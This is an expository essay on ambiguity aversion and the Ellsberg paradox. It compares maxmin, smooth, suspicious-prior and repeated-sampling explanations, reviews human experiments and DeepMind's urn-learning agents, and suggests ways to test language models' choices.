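In *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tried to build AI agents with this kind of caution. They started from meta-learning, which trains a network with memory on many related tasks so that it can handle new ones. Standard meta-learning produces agents that behave as though they had a single prior and maximized expected reward. Such agents are neutral about ambiguity, so the team changed the training.

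They did this in three steps, using urns of ten marbles:

1. They trained 20 agents separately on urns with white marbles (worth 0), green marbles (worth 1) and red marbles (worth −1). The agents had different random starting points, so they learned to agree about familiar urns but tended to disagree about unfamiliar ones.
2. They froze these agents and trained a top-level agent to choose between two urns. It saw only the average and the spread of the 20 agents' value estimates for each urn. Some of the urns now held blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never met. In different runs a blue marble was worth −1, 0, 1 or 2.
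3. They tested the whole system with yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it. One urn held only white marbles, and the other held a mix of red, green and yellow.

The 20 agents disagreed more about urns that held more yellow marbles. As the number of yellow marbles rose, the system chose the white urn more often if blue marbles had lost it a point in training, and the mixed urn more often if blue marbles had earned it a reward. For each value of blue, the team trained five systems and tested them on all 66 possible mixes, with 100 orderings of the marbles per mix, for a total of 33,000 choices per value. The pattern also appeared when the agents could not see an urn's contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws.

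In another experiment, agents moved around a simulated room and picked up marbles. Those with bad experiences with blue marbles picked up fewer of the new gray ones. They also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because the marbles they avoided got in the way.

The experiments show that an AI system can learn to recognize and avoid what it doesn't know, but not that it has a credal set. Grau-Moya and colleagues use the maxmin rule to define ambiguity aversion, but their top-level agent maximizes expected reward rather than looking for the worst case among the 20 estimates. In its training, disagreement among the estimates was correlated with losing a point, so a single expectation that unfamiliar marbles are bad would explain the same choices. The agents also faced a different kind of unknown from Ellsberg's, because they could see how many yellow marbles the urn held but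 not what a yellow marble was worth.

The paper argues against this kind of explanation by swapping the colors so that green marbles win and red marbles lose. Because people in Ellsberg's problem still avoid the unknown urn after the swap, Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that a single prior cannot explain ambiguity aversion. That conclusion is too broad because they hold the prior fixed during the swap. The swap therefore rules out a fixed pessimistic prior, but not suspicion that changes with the bet.

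The team also did not try a swap on their own agents, in which they offered the same yellow marbles with the payoff reversed so that any loss became a gain. An agent that believed yellow marbles would lose it a point should then have wanted them, while an agent that reacted only to disagreement should have avoided them both times.

In the same paper, the team trained a separate group of agents in an environment that tilted outcomes against whatever the agent valued. These agents came to prefer a sure result to an urn with variable payoffs, even when they could see everything in the urn. Hostile training can therefore also make an agent cautious when it knows the odds, and an experimenter who compared only a sure payoff with an unknown urn could mistake this caution for ambiguity aversion.

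Later work has turned to planning rather than directly extending the urn experiments. *Feeling Optimistic?* (2023) gives a planning agent an adjustable attitude to ambiguity and has it steer a simulated boat with a damaged rudder past reefs in changing winds. This attitude controls how willing the agent is to risk a bad outcome, and a slightly optimistic setting can outperform a standard planner that is neutral about ambiguity. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a general theory of ambiguity-averse planning for agents that make a series of decisions. It treats the unknown probabilities as random variables, and the agent's caution comes from how it evaluates the resulting spread of values. Economists had already used a similar idea to explain Ellsberg's choices without a credal set.

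### Ambiguity aversion with one prior

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) describes an agent with a single prior over the possible contents of the urn. For each possible mix, the agent works out the expected utility of a bet. It then applies a function φ to each result and averages the transformed values using its prior. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, like a square root, the agent dislikes being unsure of its chance of winning.

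Suppose the agent gives even odds to two possibilities, that the probability of red is 0.3 and that it is 0.7. Its overall probability of red is 0.5. With a square root for φ, a bet on red scores

½√0.3 + ½√0.7 ≈ 0.692.

A known chance of 0.479 gets the same score, because 0.692 squared is about 0.479. The result is the same for black, with 0.3 and 0.7 swapped. The agent therefore prefers a known urn with even odds whichever color it bets on, and would still prefer a known urn with only 48 winning balls in 100.

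This agent believes that red and black are equally likely, suspects nobody, and has no credal set. It still passes the color swap test for ambiguity aversion, because the test is based on the assumption that an agent with a single prior maximizes expected utility. Strict avoidance on both colors shows that the agent doesn't both have a fixed single prior and maximize expected utility, but it doesn't show which condition fails. The agent does consider several probabilities, but it also has weights for averaging them into one, and a credal set by definition has no such weights.

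The maxmin rule is an extreme case of this model. Klibanoff and colleagues also consider an exponential form of φ with a number α that measures how strongly the agent dislikes ambiguity. For the same two possibilities, an agent with α = 10 values each color at about 0.37, and one with α = 100 at about 0.31. As α grows, the value approaches 0.30, the maxmin value. An agent with α ≈ 3.2 has a matching probability of 0.44, the same as the maxmin agent with a set from 0.44 to 0.56, even though the two have different beliefs.

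Klibanoff and colleagues therefore warn against treating the set in the maxmin rule as a description of belief alone, because it can also reflect how cautious the agent is. For example, an agent using Ellsberg's rule might think any mix is possible but give a weight of 0.88 to its best estimate of one half. It then values a bet on each color at 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.44. Its choices between the urns fit a set from 0.44 to 0.56, although it has not ruled out any mix.

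Two experiments could help separate the smooth model from the maxmin rule. The first narrows the range of possible contents. If the possibilities move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.45 and 0.55, the known urn's advantage under the maxmin rule falls from 0.20 to 0.05, a quarter of its former size. For the agent with the square root, it falls from 0.021 to about 0.001, roughly a seventeenth. Differences that small would be hard to measure, so the test would work best on an AI model with a strong aversion to ambiguity.

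The second experiment asks the agent to divide a budget between tickets that pay on red and tickets that pay on black. A maxmin agent with the set of priors from 0.44 to 0.56 buys equal numbers as long as neither ticket costs more than about 1.27 times the other (0.56/0.44), because equal holdings pay the same whichever color comes up. The smooth agent buys equal numbers only when the prices are equal. Dembo and colleagues explain this difference in their study of human investors, but they didn't test how well the smooth model fits their data, because its parameters can't be determined from choices alone. Their finding that a worst-and-best-case model fits many people's choices better than a single prior with equal chances therefore doesn't prove that those people have credal sets.

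A researcher could give a language model the budget task unchanged. The language model might split the money evenly by default, though, so the researcher should first check that it buys more of the cheaper ticket when the urn holds exactly 50 balls of each color. If it does, but splits the money evenly when the mix is unknown and the prices differ moderately, that would favor the maxmin rule over the smooth model.

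## The view that the choice reveals one suspicious prior

An agent that avoids the unknown urn may distrust whoever filled it. On this view, the agent holds one probability distribution, maximizes expected utility, and takes the known urn because it expects to win more often there. Ellsberg rejected this explanation because most of his subjects rated red and black equally in the unknown urn. But someone who expects the experimenter to cheat on any bet would also rate the two colors equally, and would give each less than an even chance of winning.

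### Doubts about the experimenter

In *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, Kadane (1992) defends expected utility as a standard of rational choice. Most psychological experiments in which people depart from the theory don't trouble him, because people can fall short of a standard without showing that it is wrong. Ellsberg's bets and similar examples by the economist Maurice Allais are a greater threat, because following the theory in these cases is arguably unreasonable. Kadane answers that expected utility depends on the chooser's own beliefs, including beliefs about the person making the offers. If the chooser thinks there is any chance that this person is acting strategically, the paradox disappears.

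Grabiszewski (2016) notes in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* that, in the two-urn bet, even the slightest suspicion that the unknown urn is rigged can make a subject prefer the known urn, which offers exactly even odds. Nothing in the experiment's design prevents a subject from suspecting a malevolent experimenter. Suppose an agent sees a 1% chance that the unknown urn holds no winning balls and otherwise thinks the colors equally likely. Its estimated chance of winning from that urn is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so it strictly prefers the known urn.

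Schneeweiss (1968), in *Spieltheoretische Analyse des Ellsberg-Paradoxons*, used game theory to analyze the bet as a contest with the experimenter, and he returned to the subject in 1973. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, describe such a game, in which one player chooses among the bets and the other decides the mix of balls in the urn. They object that experimenters usually assume subjects see no second player.

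In such a game, the value of the unknown urn depends heavily on who moves first. Suppose the filler gains whatever the chooser loses. A filler who acts after hearing the bet can leave out the winning color, which makes the unknown urn worthless. If the filler has to act first, the chooser can toss a coin to pick a color and win half the time whatever the mix. The usual description of the urns leaves the order open, so a chooser has to guess it.

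### How one prior gives 0.44 for both colors

A suspicious agent with a fixed pessimism about red might think there is a 0.2 probability that the unknown urn holds only 20 red balls in 100, and otherwise expect even odds. It then puts the chance of red at 0.44 and the chance of black at 0.56, so it takes the known urn when red wins and the unknown urn when black wins. Swapping the winning color therefore reveals the fixed pessimism.

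The other agent thinks there is a 0.2 probability that someone has stacked the urn so that the color it bets on, whichever that is, makes up only 20 balls in 100. Otherwise it expects even odds. Its chance of winning is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44,

and the sum is the same for red and for black. This is bet-dependent suspicion. The agent takes the known urn on both colors, and its matching probability is 0.44 each time. The maxmin agent whose set runs from 0.44 to 0.56 gives exactly the same answers, so neither the color swap nor the matching probabilities can tell the two apart.

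Other suspicions also lead to a matching probability of 0.44. An agent could assign a 0.12 probability to the urn holding no winning balls, or a 0.3 probability to it holding 30. A suspicion with a probability below 0.12 wouldn't be enough, because the urn can't hold fewer than zero winning balls. The tiny doubt needed to break a tie is therefore far too small to explain a matching probability of 0.44.

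### A longer list of states

The suspicious agent doesn't break the rule that the probabilities of red and black add up to 1. It may appear to because Ellsberg's list of states leaves out possibilities that the agent has beliefs about.

In Savage's theory, a state settles everything that matters for the outcome except the agent's own choice. "The ball is red" is a proper state only if the bet has no influence on the ball. If the filler may respond to the bet, a state also has to settle which ball would come out under each possible bet. Suppose a cheating filler leaves 20 red and 20 black balls in place and, after hearing the bet, makes the other 60 the losing color. The agent above then faces three states:

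| State | Bet on red | Bet on black | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is red whichever color the agent bets on | wins | loses | 0.44 |
| The ball is black whichever color the agent bets on | loses | wins | 0.44 |
| The ball is whichever color the agent did not bet on | loses | loses | 0.12 |

The probabilities come from a single distribution and add up to 1. The two chances of winning add up to only 0.88 because there is a 0.12 probability that both bets would lose. An agent with these beliefs is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer and obeys the sure-thing principle on the longer list of states. The maxmin agent's two values also add up to 0.88, but that agent has no state in which both bets lose.

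The same device works for the three-color urn. Grant, Kline and colleagues (2016), in *A theory of robust experiments for choice under uncertainty*, add one state in which the experimenter swaps a black ball for a yellow one, or the reverse, whenever the swap makes the bet lose. The swap can't hurt a bet on black or yellow together, so that bet still pays. Give red a probability of 1/3, the extra state 2ε/3, and black and yellow (1 − ε)/3 each. With ε at 0.1, the chances of winning are:

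- bet I (red): 0.333;
- bet II (black): 0.300;
- bet III (red or yellow): 0.633;
- bet IV (black or yellow): 0.667.

The agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as most people do, and it would do so for any ε above zero.

With longer lists, much of what Savage's theorem assumes is hard to observe. It requires the agent to be able to rank every possible bet on the states, including one that pays if red and black would both have lost. But the agent places only one of the two color bets, and nobody could settle the extra bet without knowing what the filler would have done if the agent had placed the other color bet.

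### What an offer gives away

A suspicious agent may suspect only that the person proposing the bet knows more than it does, not that anyone has tampered with the urn. Ramsey saw this problem in his own method of measuring beliefs and warned that proposing a bet may change the opinion it was meant to measure.

Suppose the unknown urn holds either 30 or 70 red balls, with even odds, and its contents don't change. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the person making the offer knows the mix and has named the scarcer color as the winning one. Otherwise, the person picked the color at random. The agent's chance of winning is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44, whichever color the person names. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* applies this reasoning to a three-color urn, and argues that if the experimenter is out to exploit you, being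 asked "red or green" should make you expect fewer green balls.

Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, works out how such reasoning affects betting in general. In his main example, two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win an election. One puts the chance at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. Each then sees a private signal between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher if the Republican will win. At even stakes, the first person would bet on the Republican after any signal above 1/4 if they ignored what the other might know. But the other person will take the opposite side only after seeing a low signal, so their willingness to bet is evidence that the Republican will lose. Once both allow for this, the first person bets only after a signal above 1/2. If their initial odds had differed by a factor of four or less, they would never have bet.

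Each of these people has a single prior, yet refuses both sides of the bet over a range of odds. Economists had explained this refusal, among other behaviors, by ambiguity aversion.

In a variant with only two possible signals, Morris finds that a bettor may accept a bet at one price but refuse it at a better one. A bettor with an unfavorable signal will pay between 67 and 71 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, but refuses it at 60 cents and buys it below about 56 cents. At 60 cents, the other side sells only if their own signal was also unfavorable, and the discount is too small to make up for that news. A maxmin agent with a fixed set of priors would never do this, because it buys at any price below the lowest probability in its set. If a language model became less willing to bet on the unknown urn as the prize rose, that would suggest it was inferring something from the offer.

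Morris admits that hidden information can't explain Ellsberg's original problem if the subject can choose among bets on both colors from both urns. The experimenter may know the mix, but offering every bet at once reveals nothing about it. Morris suggests that people who still avoid the unknown urn are misapplying a sensible rule of thumb that anyone who invites you to bet either way is probably about to exploit you. They can do this without believing that this particular urn is stacked.

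The urn prompts in the language model studies are closer to a single offer than to a full menu, because each question from Tak and colleagues and from Bini and colleagues named one winning color. A model could take this as a hint that the color was scarce. Listing both colors side by side, as Kuzmics and colleagues did with human subjects, removes the hint but not the worry that someone might change the urn after the model has picked.

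### The adversary who moves last

The suspicious agent and the maxmin agent would make the same choices even if the numbers were different. An adversary who saw the bet and could impose any distribution in the credal set would choose the worst one for that bet, which is the one the maxmin rule uses. An agent certain that it faces this adversary therefore values every bet as the maxmin rule does and makes the same choice from any menu. The two readings differ in whether the credal set represents the agent's beliefs or the adversary's possible moves.

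The two readings make different predictions when the adversary no longer moves last, can no longer see the bet, or no longer has a motive to cheat. The table gives the value of a bet on either color from the unknown urn, assuming that the maxmin agent keeps the set of probabilities from 0.44 to 0.56 unless it learns the odds, and that the suspicious agent has no other reason to favor a color.

| Who or what fills the urn | Maxmin rule | Bet-dependent suspicion |
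|---|---|---|
| A stranger who may act after hearing the bet | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The same stranger, who seals the urn before anyone knows the winning color | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| A natural process with no stake in the bet | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| A friend who may stack the urn in the agent's favor after hearing the bet | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| A machine that gives every mix the same chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The friend's row is the original example in reverse, with a 0.2 probability that the winning color makes up 80 balls in 100.

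Sealing the urn is the cleanest comparison because it removes the opportunity to cheat and gives the agent no information about the mix. The other middle rows are less decisive. The subjective form of the maxmin rule leaves the set of priors up to the agent, so a maxmin agent may have a different set for a friend than for a stranger.

Even with a sealed urn, a filler who knows in advance that red will win can cheat as well as one who acts last. The winning color therefore has to be decided after the urn is closed, which a coin toss could do. The agent should choose its urn after seeing the coin, because before the toss it faces a balanced bet that the maxmin rule also values at 0.5.

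The machine in the last row does not separate the readings. In another remark in the LessWrong discussion, a commenter asks whether people would choose differently if they could verify that fair randomness had set the mix. They should under either reading, because a fair random process both removes the room for cheating and supplies the missing odds. To remove only the suspicion, an experimenter needs a filler that has no reason to cheat and whose odds are unknown.

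### An explanation that could fit any choice

The obvious objection to the suspicion account is that it is too flexible. If an agent may suspect anyone of anything, some suspicion will fit any choice it makes, so the account predicts nothing.

An experimenter can't observe which states a subject has in mind, and Savage said that he had no general rule for choosing them. Grabiszewski uses this flexibility to start from the choices and build a list of states that fits them. Each state specifies which of the available bets would win, so the four bets in the three-color problem give 16 states. Thirteen of these are impossible for a real ball, such as one where the ball is both red and green. His first solution puts a probability of only 0.1792 on the three possible states. A better one includes only one impossible state, whose probability can be as small as one likes.

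He takes that state to mean that the subject misunderstood the problem or made an arithmetic mistake, so the device doesn't require a suspicious subject. Under his assumptions, it can fit any complete and consistent ranking of a finite number of bets, provided the agent ranks each uncertain bet strictly between its best and worst possible prizes. In his example of a choice it can't fit, a tourist passes up a vacation in Georgia that is sure to be good for one in Hawaii that might not be, because she wants to find out what Hawaii is like. The equivalent with urns would be turning down a certain $100 for a chance of winning $100, which no subject does in an ordinary urn experiment.

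*Rationalizability and the savage axioms* (Lo, 2000) gives a related result for an agent that chooses once from a finite set of actions, with a finite number of possible states. That choice can't distinguish expected utility from any other theory that keeps Savage's axiom P3, which requires, roughly, that a better outcome remains better in whichever state it occurs. Most theories of ambiguity aversion keep P3. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude from this that no single choice can reveal a violation of Savage's axioms unless the researcher also restricts the subject's preferences.

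In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, one choice of the known urn, with its 49 winning balls, rules out any single prior only if the subject believes the stated mix. A subject who thought that urn really held 60 winning balls could choose it and still have a single prior. Because Kuzmics and colleagues also showed their subjects sample draws, they had to assume that the order of the draws made no difference to subjects' beliefs. A model given a written prompt has no urn to inspect, but a researcher can at least check that it uses the stated numbers by asking it to choose between known urns with 49 and 55 winning balls.

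An agent that thinks the experimenter lies freely has no reason to believe that the known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Suspicion therefore explains the choice best if the agent takes every stated fact as true and expects the worst only where the description leaves something open. This belief is more specific than general distrust, though it is a reasonable way to approach a contract or a trick question.

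Researchers can also test the explanation by asking how large a suspicion it requires. Grant and colleagues regard Ellsberg's pattern as weak evidence because a vanishingly small doubt can produce it, so they propose asking subjects what sure sum of money each bet is worth to them. If someone values red at $30 and black at $20, a vanishingly small doubt can't explain the gap. A large doubt still could, but the researcher would then have a definite belief to look for.

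The suspicious reading must also be consistent across situations. Morris acknowledges that an appeal to hidden information can come close to a tautology, and he proposes a test. If explaining each of an agent's choices requires a different suspicion about what the other party knows, he would count that as compelling evidence of real ambiguity aversion. For an AI model, the test would vary who or what fills the urn and track what the model would have to believe each time. If the model avoids a stranger's urn because the stranger might cheat, it should be more willing to choose the urn when it is sealed before anyone knows the winning color. If it isn't, a defender of the suspicious reading has to add that the model distrusts the seal or the coin, and each addition makes the explanation less believable.

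The suspicious reading therefore predicts that avoidance will rise and fall with the urn filler's opportunity and motive to cheat. The maxmin rule alone does not predict this. Morris suggested testing whether Ellsberg's pattern responds to emphasis on the experimenter's incentives, and later experiments have varied the filler directly.

### The case against sets of priors

Those who prefer a single prior also argue that the alternative has unwelcome consequences. In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who considers Ellsberg's choices rational responses to ambiguity must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. Their own explanation, which resembles Morris's rule of thumb, is that people learn habits that serve them well where others can manipulate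 the odds, and misapply them in the laboratory.

The coin bet, in which a fair coin picks the color, shows how a credal set can lead an agent to avoid information. The maxmin agent values this bet at 0.5, but once it sees the coin, it holds a plain bet on one color, which it values at only 0.44. It will then switch to a known urn with 48 winning balls if it can, whichever way the coin fell. Looking at the coin therefore leaves it with a 0.48 chance of winning instead of 0.5, so it would give up a little to avoid looking. An expected-utility agent with a fixed prior has no reason to avoid free information, because it can look and then act as it would have anyway.

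This argument is about how a rational agent should choose, and a language model may not be rational in this sense. The argument still suggests a test, which is to offer the model a free look at the coin. A model that refused would behave more like the maxmin agent than like one with a fixed prior. The test isn't conclusive, because a maxmin agent that sticks to its original plan after seeing the coin would have no reason to refuse.

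Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he does not return to a single prior. On his account, a rational agent under ambiguity looks for robust choices and has no separate wish to avoid ambiguity. Which choices are robust depends on the options available, so the agent may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency across menus. If Nehring is right, an AI model's inconsistent choices across menus would not show that its beliefs are confused.

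### Bets judged as if they were repeated

A single prior can also explain Ellsberg's pattern without suspicion. Schneeweiss (1999), in *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling*, proposes that people know there will be only one draw but judge the bet, perhaps subconsciously, by their average winnings, as if they would draw from the same urn many times and put the ball back each time.

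For the known urn, that average is almost certain to be close to half the prize. For the unknown urn, it settles near the true share of winning balls, which could be high or low, and more draws don't remove that uncertainty. Someone who dislikes risk will prefer the known urn whichever color they bet on, even if they think red and black are equally likely.

Let *p* be the share of winning balls in the unknown urn, with an expected value of one half and variance *V*(*p*), and count a win as 1. After *n* draws, the variance of the average winnings is

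- known urn: 1/(4*n*);
- unknown urn: E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n* + *V*(*p*).

As *n* grows, the first shrinks to zero and the second to *V*(*p*). Schneeweiss uses the utility function *u*(*x*) = (1 + *a*)*x* − *ax*², where *a* measures the dislike of risk. With very many draws, the known urn has an expected utility of 1/2 + *a*/4, and the unknown urn's expected utility is lower by *aV*(*p*).

Suppose *a* is 1 and the agent thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 winning balls. *V*(*p*) is then 0.0625, so the known urn scores 0.75 and the unknown urn 0.6875. A known urn with a 0.44 chance of winning would score about the same as the unknown one. So under the repeated-sampling account, an agent that suspects nobody and has no credal set can also have a matching probability of 0.44 for both colors.

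Risk aversion matters here because the imagined average may fall anywhere between losing every time and winning every time. With a single draw (*n* = 1), risk aversion can't matter, and the agent is indifferent between the urns. The account also fits Ellsberg's expectation that people would switch to the unknown odds once the known ones became bad enough.

Schneeweiss acknowledges a weakness in his proposal: it clears people of violating the sure-thing principle but implies that they misunderstand the experiment, since they know that only one ball will be drawn. He thinks the mistake is natural because practical decisions under uncertainty often involve repetition, as when an entrepreneur buys shares in a firm whose profits vary from year to year. This explanation is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence that people think this way.

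On this account, sealing the urn should make no difference, because nobody in the story is trying to cheat, but changing the number of draws might. A researcher could tell a model in one run that the prize depends on a single draw, and in a separate run that it depends on the average of a hundred draws from the same urn. A model that treats one draw as many should avoid the unknown urn about as strongly in both runs. If a model is indifferent between the urns for one draw but avoids the unknown urn for a hundred, ordinary risk aversion explains the difference.

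## The view that neither belief explains the choice

A chooser can avoid the unknown urn without any belief about what it holds. People may prefer stated odds out of habit, dislike complicated bets, or get the arithmetic wrong. A language model may give the answer that usually follows this kind of question in its training text.

One way to test this is to offer a bet on the unknown urn that is at least as good as the known urn whatever the unknown urn holds, and better for some mixes. Taking the known urn is then a dominated choice, and someone who takes it anyway can't be guarding against a bad mix.

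### Two balls that must match

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, built an experiment on such a bet. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back and draws again. The bet wins if the two balls have the same color. If *p* is the share of red balls, the chance of two reds is *p*² and the chance of two blues is (1 − *p*)², so the chance of winning is

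*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)².

The last term can't be negative, so the chance is never below one half. It is 50% for an even mix, 52% for a 60–40 mix and 62.5% for a 75–25 mix. The unknown urn therefore wins at least as often as a known urn with 50 balls of each color, which wins exactly half the time.

A hostile filler therefore can't lower the chance of winning below 0.5, which is the chance when the urn holds 50 balls of each color. Hearing the bet first doesn't help the filler, because the bet names no color. A maxmin agent that considers every mix values the bet at 0.5, the same as the known urn. An agent with a single prior should prefer the unknown urn unless it is certain that the mix is even. If it thinks all 101 mixes are equally likely, it puts its chance of winning at 0.67.

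Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people online, a sample representative of the US in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed checks for attention and consistency. Each bet paid $3 or nothing. For each bet, subjects went through a list of sums and marked the ones they would rather have than the bet, which shows how much they valued it. They did not choose between the urns directly. One group of 158 also priced bets on an urn filled by a lottery that gave every mix the same chance.

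| Bet | Chance of winning | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, known urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| One ball, unknown urn | unknown | $1.06 |
| Two matching balls, known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two matching balls, unknown urn | at least 50% | $1.01 |
| One ball, urn filled by lottery | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two matching balls, urn filled by lottery | 67% | $1.04 |

Jabarian and Lazarus say in their abstract that 55% of subjects made the dominated choice, but in their introduction they say 45%. Both figures are correct, for different comparisons. 54.9% of subjects priced a single draw from the known urn above the two-ball bet on the unknown urn, and 44.6% priced the known urn higher when both bets used two balls.

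The lower figure, 44.6%, is the better measure of how many people avoided the unknown urn, because the 17-cent gap behind the higher figure mixes two effects. About half of that gap appears between the one-ball and two-ball bets on the known urn, where the odds are known and identical. The other half, 8.6 cents, appears when the unknown urn replaces the known one. Even the 44.6% probably includes some people who were indifferent and named slightly different prices by accident. The average gap of 8.6 cents is firmer evidence, because chance alone would almost never produce it.

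### Whether the subjects understood the bet

Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that many people dislike ambiguity itself, and not only the bad outcomes it might bring. This conclusion depends on subjects having understood that an uneven mix could only help them. To check, the researchers asked 179 subjects to price the two-ball bet on urns with stated limits. The average price was $0.99 for an urn with 40 to 60 red balls, $1.32 for 60 to 100 and $2.08 for 95 to 100. Of these subjects, 147 never priced a more even urn above a less even one.

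Most subjects therefore understood that an almost entirely red urn is likely to produce a match. That is easier to see than that a completely unknown urn is at least as good as an even one. Subjects who priced the urns with stated limits first did not value the unknown urn more, but they were only half the group, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect.

The urn filled by lottery is a bigger problem for their conclusion. Subjects knew that every mix was equally likely, so they could work out that the two-ball bet had a 67% chance of winning. They still valued it about 13 cents below a single draw with a 50% chance. Unknown odds can't explain this discount, because the odds could be calculated. The discount was larger for the unknown urn, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the effect may come from how hard the bet is to evaluate, and Jabarian and Lazarus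 accept that a dislike of ambiguity is difficult to separate from a dislike of complexity.

Suspicion about the draws could also explain the result. Someone who could refill the urn after the first ball could make a match unlikely. Jabarian and Lazarus tested this with bets that used one ball from each urn. If the unknown urn comes first, the ball from the known urn has an even chance of matching it, however the unknown urn was filled. If the known urn comes first, a cheat could look at the ball and then stack the unknown urn against it. A subject who feared this should pay less when the known urn comes first. The prices differed by less than two cents on average, which could be due to chance.

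A credal set can explain the avoidance similarly. Suppose an agent thinks the two balls may come from different mixes, and allows the probability of red to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 on each draw separately. In the worst case, it is 0.7 on one draw and 0.3 on the other, so the chance of a match is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The maxmin rule then favors the known urn.

Jabarian and Lazarus couldn't rule out that subjects thought of the single urn as two. On average, subjects paid about the same for two draws from one unknown urn as for one draw from each of two separately filled unknown urns. To test this, they suggest a bet on an urn of 100 balls, where subjects are told that at least 95 share a color but not which color. Two draws from this urn match at least 90.5% of the time, but someone who pictured two such urns might put the chance of a match near one half.

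### Two free draws before the bet

Kuzmics and colleagues stayed closer to Ellsberg's problem. They offered their usual three bets, each paying $10 for a win: one on the known urn, which had 49 winning balls, one on green from the unknown urn, and one on yellow from the unknown urn. Before the draw that counted, subjects would see two balls drawn from the unknown urn with replacement. Each subject stated in advance which bet to place after each of the four possible pairs of colors.

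The subject can bet on the color of the first free ball, choosing green after green–green or green–yellow and yellow after yellow–green or yellow–yellow. This plan wins when the ball that counts matches the first one, so its chance of winning is again *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is now the share of green balls. That chance is at least 50% whatever the urn holds, compared with 49% for the known urn.

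Eighteen of the 27 students chose dominated plans. Thirteen of them chose the same plan: betting on green after two greens, betting on yellow after two yellows, and taking the known urn after one ball of each color. Three others took the known urn after every pair. As in the version without free draws, an agent with a single prior would never take the known urn. A maxmin agent that considered every mix and judged each plan as a whole would bet on the color of one of the free balls. That guarantees a 50% chance of winning, while the 13 students' plan guarantees only 49.5%.

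This popular plan lowers the chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, an expected loss of no more than five cents. One ball of each color comes up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. In those cases, betting on the first ball's color wins 50% of the time and betting on the known urn wins 49% of the time. A slight dislike of the unknown urn or a little carelessness would be enough to explain most of the dominated choices.

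For a maxmin agent that answers the four questions one at a time, the popular plan may not be a mistake. Suppose that after one ball of each color, the lowest probability in the agent's credal set is 0.43 for both green and yellow. After two greens, the lowest probability of green is 0.60, as is the lowest probability of yellow after two yellows. An agent that answers each question as if it had already seen the balls will choose what the 13 students chose. Kuzmics and colleagues argue that subjects made a single decision about a whole plan, so the theory should apply to the plan. But a student filling in four answers on a screen may not have thought of them as one plan. The two-ball bet avoids this problem because it involves no decision between the first draw and the second.

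Suspicion about the contents can't justify the dominated plans, since betting on the first ball's color is safe for any mix, so the subject would have to suspect the draws. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that, after a mixed pair, the known urn is the worse choice for anyone who accepts its stated contents and treats the order of the draws as irrelevant. For such a person, green–yellow–green, which wins under the first-ball plan, is exactly as likely as yellow–green–green, which loses.

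A suspicious subject therefore has to believe that the order matters, perhaps because the free draws are bait. Even a small doubt would be enough. If the mix is even, a 3% chance that the last ball always comes out in the losing color lowers the plan's chance of winning from 50% to 48.5%, just below the known urn's chance. In the laboratory, a randomly chosen student drew the balls in front of everyone, and subjects could inspect the boxes afterwards.

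Kuzmics and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yang and Yao (2017) that doesn't depend on small differences in the chance of winning. It paid a prize if the first ball was white and an equal prize if the second was red. The average payout is the same for every mix, but payouts vary most when the mix is even, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the unknown urn. Between 27% and 52% of subjects, depending on the version, violated the predictions of the standard theories.

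### When the odds are known but hard to work out

If people avoid the unknown urn because it is hard to evaluate, they should also avoid complicated bets with known odds. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested this with four urns of ten balls. Subjects picked a color to bet on from each urn and then named the lowest price they would accept for the bet. In one experiment, 104 people could win $2 (Canadian) per urn, and in another, 38 people could win $20.

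| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn by lottery from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, with even odds | $0.95 | $7.74 |

All the urns except the unknown one give an even chance of winning. Yet in the $2 experiment, subjects discounted the urn whose mix was drawn by lottery from 11 possibilities by 13 cents, compared with 18 cents for the unknown urn. In both experiments, subjects discounted odds that were known but took two steps to work out roughly two-thirds as much as unknown odds.

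The same people also tend to apply both discounts. Of the 142 subjects, 23 put the same price on all three urns with known odds, and 22 of those put that price on the unknown urn too. Among the other 119, only 6 priced the unknown urn the same as the simple one. Only one subject priced the three known urns equally and the unknown urn lower, as a maxmin agent that multiplies known probabilities correctly should, and as an agent that suspects only the unknown urn should.

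The test requires exactly equal prices, so more than one person may have held either belief. Seventeen subjects named the expected value of every bet and so passed both tests, while people who set prices by feel will usually fail both. Some of the link may therefore come from how carefully people answered.

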